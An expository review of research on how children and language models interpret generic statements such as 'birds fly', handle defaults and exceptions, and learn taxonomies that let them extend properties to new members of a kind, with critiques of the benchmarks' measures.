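Even toddlers can be sensitive to the difference between a generic and a statement about one individual. In *Two-year-olds use the generic/nongeneric distinction …* (2011), 244 children heard either "Blicks drink milk" or "This blick drinks milk" while an experimenter made a toy drink. The children could then copy the action with the same toy or with another blick. The wording influenced what the 30-month-olds did, but not what the 24-month-olds did.

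### Two models and a hundred categories

Padmanabhan and colleagues gave their ten vision-language models the same two pretests as the children. The pretest on "all" and "some" eliminated most of the models. Many of the models tended to answer No to any question about "all", even when told that there were 20 blocks on a table and 20 of them were red. Only the versions of Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters were nearly perfect on every type of question, in both pictures and text.

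For the main experiment, the researchers chose 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories that both models had recognized without error. In a typical question, the models were shown a picture of a bear, told that all bears have the T9 hormone and asked whether "this bear" has it too. The text-only version used "my bear" instead. With 40 wordings and three types of premise, there were 12,000 text questions and 60,000 with pictures. In both models and both formats, the average relative probability of Yes was highest after "all", lower after the generic and lowest after "some".

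The generic had a weaker effect for inanimate things than for animate ones. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that people mostly use generics about animals, so the models may have learned to give generics more weight for animals. But the realistic properties were also different: biological for animals, and mostly about material or magnetism for objects. Materials carry over less reliably. Comparing only the nonsense properties, which the two groups shared, would remove this difference. Nobody appears to have run the human experiment with inanimate categories, so it isn't known whether people show the same gap.

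Every question in the main experiment was about a member of the category named in the premise, so a model that became more inclined to say Yes whenever it read "all" would produce part of the same pattern. The pretest makes this explanation less likely, because both models correctly answered No when only some of the blocks were red. A stricter check would be to ask whether a lamp has the T9 hormone, given that all bears do, since the word "all" should make no difference to that answer.

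### Inside the larger model

Next, Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for the distinction in the activations of the larger model. If they had compared only "all bears", "bears" and "some bears", any difference might have come from the words themselves. So they added a second way of saying each thing:

- "Every bear is daxable" means much the same as "All bears are daxable".
- "Certain bears are daxable" is close to "Some bears are daxable".
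- "A bear is daxable" can be a generic, like "Bears are daxable".

They gave the model 250 sentences of each of the six types, with no question attached, and recorded its activations at the last token. They then plotted the sentences in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

In the early layers, the six types were mixed. From about layer 13 of 36, sentences with similar meanings began to cluster, and by layer 18 "every" largely overlapped with "all", "certain" with "some", and "a bear" with "bears". Sorting the sentences by grammar would have grouped them differently, because "every bear" and "a bear" are singular, while "all bears" and "bears" are plural.

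However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, and the analysis may favour some kinds of feature over others. The analysis also doesn't show that the model uses these differences to answer. To show this, the researchers would have to alter the activations, for example by swapping the part that distinguishes "all" from "some", and see whether the answer changes. They acknowledge this, but note that the right part would be hard to find without building the distinction into the search.

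### Why "birds fly" survives the penguin

A single bear without the T9 hormone would refute "all bears have the T9 hormone" but not the generic "bears have the T9 hormone". It is hard to say how many exceptions a generic allows. "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" does not, although only female robins lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true even though very few of them do.

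Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, propose that a generic means that the share of the category with the property is above some threshold, without specifying the threshold. The listener fills the gap with knowledge about how common the property is in other categories:

P(share is p | generic) ∝ P(share is p) × P(threshold is below p)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the last term is p. So the listener multiplies the starting probability of each possible share by that share, which rules out zero and favours high values.

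A speaker who knows the true share, p, should use the generic if it makes p more probable to the listener than silence would. Once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, hearing the generic multiplies the listener's probability for p by p / m, where m is the average share across comparable categories. In the simplest version of the model, the probability of accepting the generic is then p / (p + m). The shares and averages in this table are invented.

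| Statement | Share in this category (p) | Average across categories (m) | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins lay eggs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Robins are female | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The statement about eggs is informative because many animals never lay them, but the statement about females isn't, because about half of nearly every animal species is female.

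The model also accounts for an asymmetry that Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) describe. Adults who read that lorches, an invented animal, have purple feathers assume that nearly all lorches do. But they also accept the sentence as true when they know that only 10% do. Suppose that in 5% of bird species every member has purple feathers, and in almost all the others none do. A listener who hears the generic rules out the species in which no member has them, which leaves mainly those in which every member does. But a speaker who knows that 10% of lorches have purple feathers compares that share with an average of only 5% across species, and accepts the sentence with a probability of 0.67. A generic can therefore lead a listener to extend a property to many more members of a kind than the speaker's evidence supports.

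Some philosophers think that no threshold can explain generics. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false. Tessler and Goodman reply that the relevant share is the one people expect among future members, which for even numbers is about half. On a rival view, generics express a more basic way of generalizing that doesn't involve counting, which would explain why people accept generics about rare but striking dangers, such as malaria. The form of a generic doesn't show whether the property is principled or merely statistical. Hu and colleagues found this distinction only in the largest models they tested.

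### Default reasoning in language models

A person who knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this default reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on yes-or-no questions based on 20 patterns of this type. Some patterns test whether a model wrongly takes an exception to one generalization as a reason to doubt another. If dogs have four legs and dogs are hairy, but Fido has only three legs, Fido is still probably hairy, just as an albino blackbird should still eat worms.

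On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus was correct 96.5% of the time and the original GPT-4 93.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Seven models were near chance and three were well below it. The models gave almost the same answers for invented kinds, such as "zarpies", as for familiar ones (a correlation of 0.95), so the good results don't depend on facts the models already knew about birds or dogs.

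Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among those that answered more than 75% of questions correctly, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points, though an early version of GPT-4o improved by 17. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read incorrect answers from three of the models and found that some treated a generic as a claim about every member of a kind, so that an exception refuted it. Others required strict logical proof when the question was only about what was reasonable.

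A separate comparison tested these confusions directly, using three versions of the same patterns. The first asked whether a conclusion reasonably follows from a generic, the second whether it deductively follows from the generic, and the third whether it deductively follows when the premise begins with "all". The correct answer is No only for the second. The table shows the average share of Yes answers across the 28 models for the four patterns whose premises remain consistent with "all".

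| Premises and conclusion | Generic, reasonably follows | Generic, deductively follows | "All", deductively follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly, Tweety is a bird → Tweety flies | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, plus "Tweety is a sparrow" | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| The same as the first, plus "Whales swim" | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| Adults have driving licences, Mary has none → Mary isn't an adult | 80% | 66% | 69% |

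Replacing a generic with "all" made hardly any difference. This doesn't quite prove that the models interpreted both the same way, because some may have answered Yes to nearly everything or taken "deductively" to mean "sensibly". Kirkpatrick and Sterken also scored the answers against expert judgments and did not test ordinary people, who might do no better than the models. Earlier psychological experiments found that people often hesitate to apply a default to an individual that is an exception to another default, as Fido is.

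People also confuse generics with "all" statements, so they may accept "all ducks lay eggs", although drakes don't. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 that found the same overgeneralization in language models. Those studies are now mainly of historical interest, but newer base models (those not trained as assistants) still have difficulty with context.

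### Red airplanes and broken airplanes

Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether models adjust a property to the context in this way. They used 199 category-feature pairs. People supplied 100 of them: 50 about objects, 34 stereotypes about nationalities and 16 about gender. The other 99 came from what the models most often wrote about the same categories.

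For each pair, the researchers compared the probability of the feature word with that of the model's most probable next token:

G = log P(fast | "Airplanes are") − log P(most probable token | "Airplanes are")

G is zero if "fast" is the model's top choice and negative otherwise. Mun and colleagues expected it to fall in this order:

1. A strengthening context, such as "Airplanes with strong engines are".
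2. The plain sentence, "Airplanes are".
3. An irrelevant context, such as "Red airplanes are", which should be about level with the plain sentence.
4. A weakening context, such as "Airplanes with broken engines are".
5. A contradicting context, such as "Slow airplanes are".

The models tested were ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. Both families have public training data. The table shows how often each comparison came out as expected; chance is 50%.

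| Expected result | Smallest Pythia | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain at least about as high as irrelevant | 71% | 96% (Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B) |
| Strengthening above plain | 82% | 51% (Pythia 6.9B), 50% (OLMo 3 32B) |
| Irrelevant above weakening | 45% to 58% at every size | 45% to 58% at every size |
| Weakening above contradicting | 10% to 24% at every size | 10% to 24% at every size |

Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the plain association more strongly and so respond less to context. To look for support in the training data, they sampled up to 4,000 excerpts for each pair and used another model to classify how each excerpt expressed the association. Models tended to do better on pairs with more strengthening contexts in the data, and worse on pairs with more verbatim statements or unexplained exceptions. But the correlations were weak (0.21 at most), and only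 two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models did badly on blueberries and antioxidants, which is an extreme case. Of the excerpts that mentioned both, 67% simply stated that blueberries are rich in antioxidants, compared with a median of 0.7% for such statements across all pairs.

### Training on "valins are poor"

Ordinary training data differ in too many ways to show what causes what, so Mun and colleagues also trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch. The training text was a collection of simple children's stories, to which they added stories about two invented categories. Valins are poor and pezzdens, which have engines, are fast. The added stories conveyed the association in different ways:

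- Repetition: the story states that valins are poor, without further details about them.
- Instances: Lila, Max and Sam are all poor valins who differ in age, height and eye colour.
- Exceptions: Tara is a valin and is not poor, and the story gives no reason.
- Contexts: valins are poor when there is a flood, or are not poor because they won a prize.

Six versions of the model learned from one of these types alone, from a random mixture of all of them, or from a mixture ordered from easy to hard. The table shows the average over the four comparisons and the results for two of them.

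| Added stories | All four comparisons | Plain at least about as high as irrelevant | Strengthening above plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 51% | 62% | – |
| Ordered mixture | 49% | 46% | 51% |
| Contexts only | 49% | 35% | 62% |
| Repetition only | 47% | 90% | 3% |
| Instances only | 45% | 56% | 29% |
| Exceptions only | about 40% | 17% | – |

Mun and colleagues conclude that a model learns to use a generalization flexibly when its training includes varied ways of expressing it, and that verbatim repetition hinders this. The best evidence is in the last column. After training on repetition alone, "poor" was almost never more likely following "the valins with no money are" than following the plain sentence, but after training on contexts it usually was. Training on exceptions alone mostly erased the default, as one would expect if the model had never read that valins are poor.

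The overall averages are much weaker evidence. A model could average 50% by memorizing "valins are poor" and making "poor" less probable the more a sentence differs from it. It would correctly rank the plain sentence above the irrelevant context ("the short valins are", which differs by one word), and the irrelevant context above the weakening one ("the valins with a lot of coins are", which differs by several), but it would fail the other two comparisons. The model trained on repetition comes close to this pattern, scoring 90% and 87% on the first two comparisons and 3% and 8% on the others. The random mixture's 51% beats repetition's 47%, but it is about what this memorization would score. The study also estimated its margins of error from successive stages of the same training runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

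### How much comes from the measure

The same problem affects the apparent effects of model size. The comparison between plain and irrelevant contexts allows "red airplanes" to score slightly higher than "airplanes", but sets no limit on how much lower it may score. A model that didn't extend speed to red airplanes would therefore pass, so the rise from 71% to 96% doesn't show that larger models generalize better. This rise and the decline for strengthening contexts may reflect a single trend, in which larger models score the plain sentence higher relative to every longer one.

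Part of that trend could come from subtracting the most probable token. In this invented example, the better engines double the probability of "fast", but G falls.

| Beginning of sentence | P(fast) | P(most probable token) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes are | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.6 |
| Airplanes with strong engines are | 0.04 | 0.40 | −2.3 |

If larger models are more confident about how a detailed sentence continues, for example with "able", they will fail this comparison more often even though they respond correctly to the engines. Larger models may also have learned more about what people bother to write. A writer who mentions that an airplane is red probably wants to say something related to its colour, so "fast" is an unlikely next word even if they would agree that red airplanes are fast.

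The contradicting contexts have a different flaw. Most of them use the opposite of the feature word, as in "slow airplanes are fast" or "unintelligent pigs are intelligent". Opposites often occur near each other in text, so "slow" may make "fast" more probable. A model that knew nothing about airplanes should pass around half the time, so a pass rate of 10% to 24% suggests that the scores are systematically biased in the wrong direction.

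To support the measure, Mun and colleagues had another model judge what the tested models wrote freely after similar openings. These judgments agreed well with the probability scores across 12 combinations of model and comparison (a correlation of 0.88). However, the four comparisons differ so much that they could produce a high correlation even if the effects of size were wrong. The models' knowledge of what people usually write would also influence both the free text and the probability scores.

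These problems least affect the finding that large models barely distinguish irrelevant contexts from weakening ones, because both kinds of context add words. But some of those contexts are questionable, such as "pigs under red lights", which is supposed to weaken the link between pigs and pink. A better test would compare "airplanes with strong engines are fast" directly with "airplanes with broken engines are fast". These sentences have the same structure and length, and comparing them doesn't require the plain sentence. The test would also score the probability of "fast" itself, without subtracting anything.

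### Statements about groups of people

Generics about people can make a group seem like a natural kind. In a 2012 study by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, four-year-olds and adults read about Zarpies, an invented group of people of varied race, age and sex. They were more likely to think of the group's traits as inborn after reading sentences such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers" than after "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers". Parents who came to hold such beliefs also used more generics when they talked to their children about Zarpies. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023) cites this study as evidence that generic language passes essentialist beliefs from one generation to the next.

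Seeing a group as a kind may not require believing in a hidden nature, though. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, generics led children aged four to nine to accept explanations that appeal to the kind, like "because it is a barn". They did so about as often when the generics described cultural traits (84%) as biological ones (91%). A child can therefore expect the next Zarpie to eat flowers because Zarpies teach each other to, and may expect a Zarpie raised elsewhere not to.

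When a language model extends a property too far across a social group, it produces a stereotype. To measure how widely a model takes a property to apply, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues put "all", "most", "some" or nothing before a sentence such as "tigers have stripes" and checked which version made "stripes" most probable. Averaging over the whole sentence had failed to detect the effect of these words. On real sentences that already contained one of the words, the method usually recovered the right one. For generics about all sorts of things, "all" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time and "some" about 18%.

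The researchers then applied the method to 504 stereotypes, including some about invented peoples. The version of Mistral 7B without assistant training most often favoured "all" for negative stereotypes, such as "craguils are murderers", and "most" for positive ones. Putting "people who are" before the name of a real group shifted the preference towards "some". The version trained as an assistant chose "all" less often for real groups, but still often chose it for invented ones, even with that wording. Assistant training may have made the model cautious about particular groups rather than about groups in general.

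This is still indirect evidence of projection, because writers who begin a sentence with "all" and the name of a people may be especially likely to end it with an insult. A model that had learned this pattern would favour "all" even if it did not extend the insulting property to a new craguil. LECAT has a different problem with social groups, because its expected order rewards a model for keeping a stereotype such as "men are childish" in irrelevant contexts.

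The question about bears could be adapted to test projection over social groups more directly. A prompt could describe craguils as an invented group of people, state "All craguils are dishonest", "Craguils are dishonest" or "Some craguils are dishonest", and ask whether a particular craguil is dishonest. Other prompts would use a positive trait such as honesty, and both traits would also be tested with craguils as animals in a fable. If the generic statement raised the relative probability of Yes more for dishonesty than for honesty, but only when the craguils were people, the model would be projecting bad traits too readily across human groups.

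## How training forms kinds and spreads new facts

The prompt "craguils are dishonest" names the group that has the trait. Most training text is less explicit. It mentions that one animal flies and another has fins, and the model has to infer which things belong together. Simple neural networks can form these groups just by learning to predict features, and what they learn also determines how far a new fact spreads.

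### From a table of features to a taxonomy

Quillian proposed an early theory in which people store a taxonomy in memory, with each widely shared property stored only once, at a high level. McClelland and Rogers describe it in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*. To decide whether a canary has skin, a person would look under "canary", then "bird", then "animal". A newly discovered bird would immediately inherit every property stored under "bird".

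In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) proposed that this sort of knowledge can instead lie in the connections of a neural network that learns gradually from experience. When they trained one to predict the properties of animals and plants, its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Infants seem to follow a similar order, grasping broad categories before subtler ones over their first year (Rogers and McClelland, *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*).

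*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why this happens, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has an input for each item, a middle layer and an output for each feature, and it only multiplies and adds. The table adapts the paper's example, with 1 marking a feature that the item has.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
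|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A method called singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast among the items with the features that go with it, and has a strength, *s*. This table has four:

- What all the items have in common: *s* = 2.65
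- Animals versus plants: *s* = 1.73
- Canary versus salmon: *s* = 1
- Oak versus rose: *s* = 1

The contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the one between the canary and the salmon because it helps to predict six features of four items, rather than two features of two items. If the network starts out knowing almost nothing, the time it needs to learn a pattern is roughly

t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

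where τ sets the overall speed of learning and ε is the tiny strength that each pattern has at the start. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the network learns what everything has in common by time 3.0, animals versus plants by 4.3 and the finer contrasts by 6.9. A network without the middle layer doesn't divide by *s*. It needs between 6.9 and 7.9 for every pattern, so it has no clear stages.

A network that learns broad distinctions before fine ones makes temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned what everything has in common, its output for "salmon fly" is 0.25. The output rises to 0.5 when the network learns to tell animals from plants, because one of the two animals flies, and falls to 0 only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children's belief that worms have bones, which the children can't have learned from experience.

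The network can also learn a new property of a familiar item. Suppose it learns that canaries have property *x* by changing only the connections between the middle layer and *x*. How strongly it then predicts *x* for another item is

projection = (h₁ · h₂) / (h₁ · h₁)

where h₁ is the list of middle-layer activations for the canary and h₂ is the list for the other item. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. The next table applies the formula to the four items at three stages of learning.

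| What the network has learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what everything has in common | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animals versus plants | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Also the finer contrasts | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The network extends the property to everything at first, then mainly to animals, and by the end it extends it much less even to the other animal. Children's projections also narrow with age. But the formula doesn't depend on what *x* is, so a bone, a hunting technique and a smear of mud would all spread to the salmon equally. This network therefore meets none of the requirements about different types of property. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple network can't adjust its calculations to the context.

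### Which groupings the network picks up

People readily learn the category of dogs, but not that of red things that can't swim. Saxe and colleagues explain the difference with a measure of coherence for a category hidden among unrelated objects and features:

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × (objects in category × features in category) / √(all objects × all features)

Here *p* is the probability that a member has one of the category's features, and *q* is the probability that an object has any feature outside this pattern. The network learns nothing about the category if C is 1 or less and learns it better as C rises above 1.

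For example, if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, the first part of the formula is 1. In a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects with 40 features in common has a C of 1,600 / 1,265, or 1.26, so the network can learn it. If the 40 objects had only two features in common, C would be 0.06. White things are like the second category because they share little besides their colour.

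This explains well how a learner could find groups whose members share many properties, without anybody naming the groups. But members of a kind also share those properties for a common underlying reason, which the network does not represent. It would treat coincidental similarities the same way as similarities caused by a shared biology.

### Eight invented entities

Language models learn from sentences rather than tables, and they are far more complicated than the network in this theory. Misra and colleagues found projection by category in models they fine-tuned on true-or-false questions, which left open whether ordinary training is enough to produce it. Jan Sobotka and colleagues tested this in *Latent Taxonomies* by adding facts about invented entities to the training text of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2.

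The eight entities had names such as "ruper" and "bisder". They formed a tree with three levels, in which one group of eight split into two groups of four and then into four pairs. Each group had two properties of its own, and each entity had the properties of every group it belonged to. No sentence mentioned the groups, so a model could discover the tree only from which entities shared properties.

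One entity also had an extra property, the probe, as in the sentence "bisder chubbles bragely". The other member of its pair was the target, and the training text contained no sentence about whether the target had the probe. Each of the remaining six entities had a different extra property as a control.

| Entity | Properties in common with the target | Extra property in the training text |
|---|---|---|
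| Target | – | None |
| Its partner | 6 | The probe |
| The other two in its group of four | 4 | One control each |
| The remaining four | 2 | One control each |

The researchers continued the normal training of partly trained models for 10,000 steps. In each of the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 stretches of text contained the invented facts, which appeared in random order and in 30 different sentence forms. The invented text made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

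To measure projection, the researchers compared how probable the model considered the probe and the controls for the target:

induction advantage = average over sentence forms of [log P(probe | target) − average log P(control | target)]

An advantage of 1.5, for example, makes the probe about 4.5 times as probable as a typical control. A model that had not learned the tree should score around zero, because the training text mentioned the probe and the controls equally often. Ten of the 12 sentence forms in the test did not occur in the training text. The researchers gave the competing properties the same verb and compared only the final adverbs, which had the same number of tokens, so the advantage could not be explained by familiar sentences or shorter answers.

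In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe became more probable for the target than the controls did, but it was less probable than for the entity that had it. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between the probe and the controls disappeared. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction is enough to produce projection along a taxonomy, even when no text mentions the categories.

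This result isn't evidence that the models use categories rather than similarity, because the target's partner was in the same category and also shared more properties with the target than any other entity did. Sloman's feature-based account would predict the same result without a taxonomy. A test that separates the two explanations would need an invented equivalent of the dolphin, which has more in common with another category than with its own.

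### Finding the tree inside the models

Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that entities in the same small group should also have similar internal representations. The researchers checked this by comparing activations at the last token of each name. In both models, entities from the same pair had the most similar activations, followed by those from the same group of four, then the rest.

They also used a clustering method that joins the most similar entities into pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on. After the models learned the invented facts, but not before, the method reproduced the invented tree perfectly in OLMo 2 and came close in Pythia. The method always produces a tree of this shape, which made the task easier, but there are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

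### More training, larger models and forgetting

Models that had more ordinary training beforehand generally extended properties more strongly along the new taxonomy. The researchers took versions of Pythia and OLMo 2 saved at different points, from untrained to fully trained, and trained each on the same invented text. They kept the learning rate constant so that the more-trained versions did not benefit from larger weight updates. Training on unrelated text apparently prepares a model to find groups in new text.

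Larger models projected less strongly, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (one billion to seven billion). *Latent Taxonomies* suggests that a large model can memorize each fact so quickly that it gains little from grouping the entities, whereas a small one learns the facts more easily by picking up what the entities have in common. The larger Pythia models did memorize the facts faster, which supports this explanation.

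However, each model in this comparison kept the learning rate from its original training, so the models differed in more than size. Models of every size were also trained on the same amount of invented text, although developers normally train larger models on more data. A larger model might catch up if it saw more of the text. The result is best read as a warning that a model may recall a new fact without extending it to similar cases.

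When the researchers stopped adding the invented text after 5,000 steps, the models lost both the facts and the projections within a few hundred steps. Adding the text occasionally might not have prevented this, because in early trials with less frequent invented text, the models never learned the facts. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with 32 times as much text per step, as in the original Pythia training, which reduced the invented text to about 0.1% of the total. The probe still had an advantage over the controls, but the advantage took longer to appear.

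### Prompts that follow or contradict the training

In another experiment, the researchers trained one-billion-parameter versions of both models on the shared properties only. The probe and the controls first appeared in the prompt. Both models extended the probe to the target more readily than the controls, so they could apply a taxonomy from training to a new fact in the prompt. The 160-million-parameter Pythia was unsuitable for this test because it couldn't copy a property from the prompt when an entity's name came up again.

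Facts in the prompt could also override what the models had learned in training. The models had learned that entity A was most like B, but the prompt gave A and C the same properties. The more times the prompt repeated the full list of these new facts, the more the models extended an additional property of A to C, until they extended it to C more than to B. A user can therefore correct an outdated taxonomy in the prompt, but a misleading prompt can also override a correct taxonomy.

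All these experiments used a small tree of categories without overlaps or exceptions. Real categories have both, and the best grouping depends on the property, as with chickens, tigers and hawks. In the invented tree, one ordering was right for every property, and no property was accidental, like dust or a cracked screen. The results show that training can create a taxonomy that a model uses to extend properties to new cases, but they don't show that training teaches the model when to ignore it.

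### The geometry of nested categories

Researchers have also looked for taxonomies of real things inside trained models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma and Llama 3 represent more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of kinds. They started from the idea that a model represents a concept such as "animal" by a vector with a direction and a length.

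If a model can switch from birds to fish without becoming any less likely to talk about animals, the difference between the two should be at right angles to the direction for animals. With only two numbers, the vectors might look like this:

- Animal: (1, 0)
- Bird: (1, 0.8)
- Fish: (1, −0.8)

The first number indicates an animal, and the second separates birds from fish. Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, concepts have this structure, and found it approximately in the vectors that the models use to choose the next token.

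Researchers dispute how much this reveals about a model's knowledge. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, including between concepts where they shouldn't. One reason is that two random vectors with thousands of numbers are almost always nearly at right angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related objection to comparisons that replace the correct parent concept with a random one. Subtracting a random vector from "mammal" leaves a vector that points partly away from the random one, so the comparison fails to give a right angle whatever the model knows about mammals. These objections show that right angles are weak evidence that a model has a taxonomy, but they don't show that it lacks one.

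Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text. For a small taxonomy of organisms, they describe this with the curve

M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where *d* is the number of steps between two words in the taxonomy and M measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart, and the curve implies that they occur together about 80% more often than chance. The figure is 18% for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and 1% for "bird" and "tree", which are four.

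Nava and Wyart proved from this assumption alone that the strongest patterns in the word vectors should separate broad branches first and finer ones later, as in Saxe and colleagues' theory. They confirmed the prediction in word2vec, a much simpler system that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Vectors calculated from the curve also formed nearly the right angles that Park and colleagues had found, although no part of the calculation was designed to represent a hierarchy.

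A model can therefore have vectors arranged like a taxonomy because of how often words occur together. A model could still rely on this arrangement to extend properties, but neither study tested whether the models do. The swaps by Rodriguez and colleagues are better evidence on that question because they changed the answers.

Models can also learn a taxonomy without relying on which names occur together. In the experiments with invented entities, each stretch of text about a shared property listed all eight names in random order, so the members of a pair did not occur together more often than other entities. The models had to rely on which properties went with which names. Both studies of real words used only single-token words and looked only at the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to earlier layers and to names of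 more than one token, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

### Changing one fact in a trained model

If a model learns that a korat is a cat, it should also predict that a korat has claws. Researchers can test this by changing one fact in a model and checking which of its other answers change. This method, called knowledge editing, was originally meant to correct errors without retraining the model. RippleEdits, a 2024 test by Cohen and colleagues, uses follow-up questions to check an edit's consequences. For example, if an edit changes who the president is, the model's answer about the president's son should change too.

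In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) applied the idea to categories. They made 976 changes to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, such as turning a Labrador into a kind of cow. They tried three methods. Fine-tuning trained the model on the new category, ROME made a targeted change to its weights, and the third method left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that". The model then answered multiple-choice questions about the animal, plant, food, drink, vehicle or instrument. Nineteen people, also told to imagine the change, answered a sample of the same questions.

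| Correct answers | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost always taught the model the new category, but the model's answers about the properties that should change were no better than guessing. The unedited model scored even lower because the wrong options included the properties of the old category. ROME and the prompt did better than chance but far worse than people. The high scores in the last row are less impressive because a model could get those questions right even if the edit had no effect.

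Rodriguez and colleagues point out that such tests expect membership alone to determine the properties, even though similarity also affects people's inferences. If a cobra turned out to be a dog, it would be so unlike other dogs that someone might reasonably doubt that it barks. But people who imagined such changes gave the expected answer 86% of the time, so this objection explains little of the difference. The problem was also not only in how the methods changed the weights, because Llama 2 failed to draw the consequences about half the time even when the prompt stated the new category.

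In the more recent experiments with invented entities, after models had learned one taxonomy, the researchers trained them on new facts that put the same entities into different groups. The models gradually stopped projecting along the old taxonomy. They learned the new one, but projected along it less strongly than models that had never learned the first. So a model can move things to new categories if the training text contains many new shared properties, but traces of the old categories interfere.

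### Learning a fact and reading it in a prompt

Editing usually changes one fact at a time. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model can infer from a large body of facts after training on them with what it can infer when they are in its prompt. The main model was Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Language models have a known weakness called the reversal curse. A model trained on "B's mother is A" often can't answer who A's son is. In one dataset, a model learned facts about fictional celebrities in the form "Daphne Barrington is the director of this film", then had to choose the name that fitted a description. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose names that had come after a description during training. With the same facts in the prompt, its accuracy was almost perfect.

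The researchers then built a taxonomy of 110 categories of animals and objects. It had the structure of real knowledge, but invented words replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The training set had 2,200 short documents. Each wrong answer in the test was a true statement about something else, so the model couldn't choose by which words sounded familiar. The questions were of four types:

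1. Rephrasing: the model recognizes a fact from the documents in different words.
2. Reversal: gruds are a type of abmes, so abmes include gruds.
3. Combining facts: gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony.
4. New category: the documents say only which larger category something belongs to, and the model has to infer its other properties.

Putting the documents in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them, especially for reversals and combined facts. Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than it had with the celebrities, probably because other facts supported the same answer. If the documents state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, both facts help a model connect eagles with birds.

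New categories remained difficult, and moving the facts into the prompt helped very little. This case is the closest of the four to projection by kind, because the only reason to think gruds are rony is that they are abmes. But the researchers used only an eighth of the documents to keep the prompt short enough, so some prompts may have lacked the one statement about the new category, unless other documents repeated it. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and a current one might search a long prompt more reliably.

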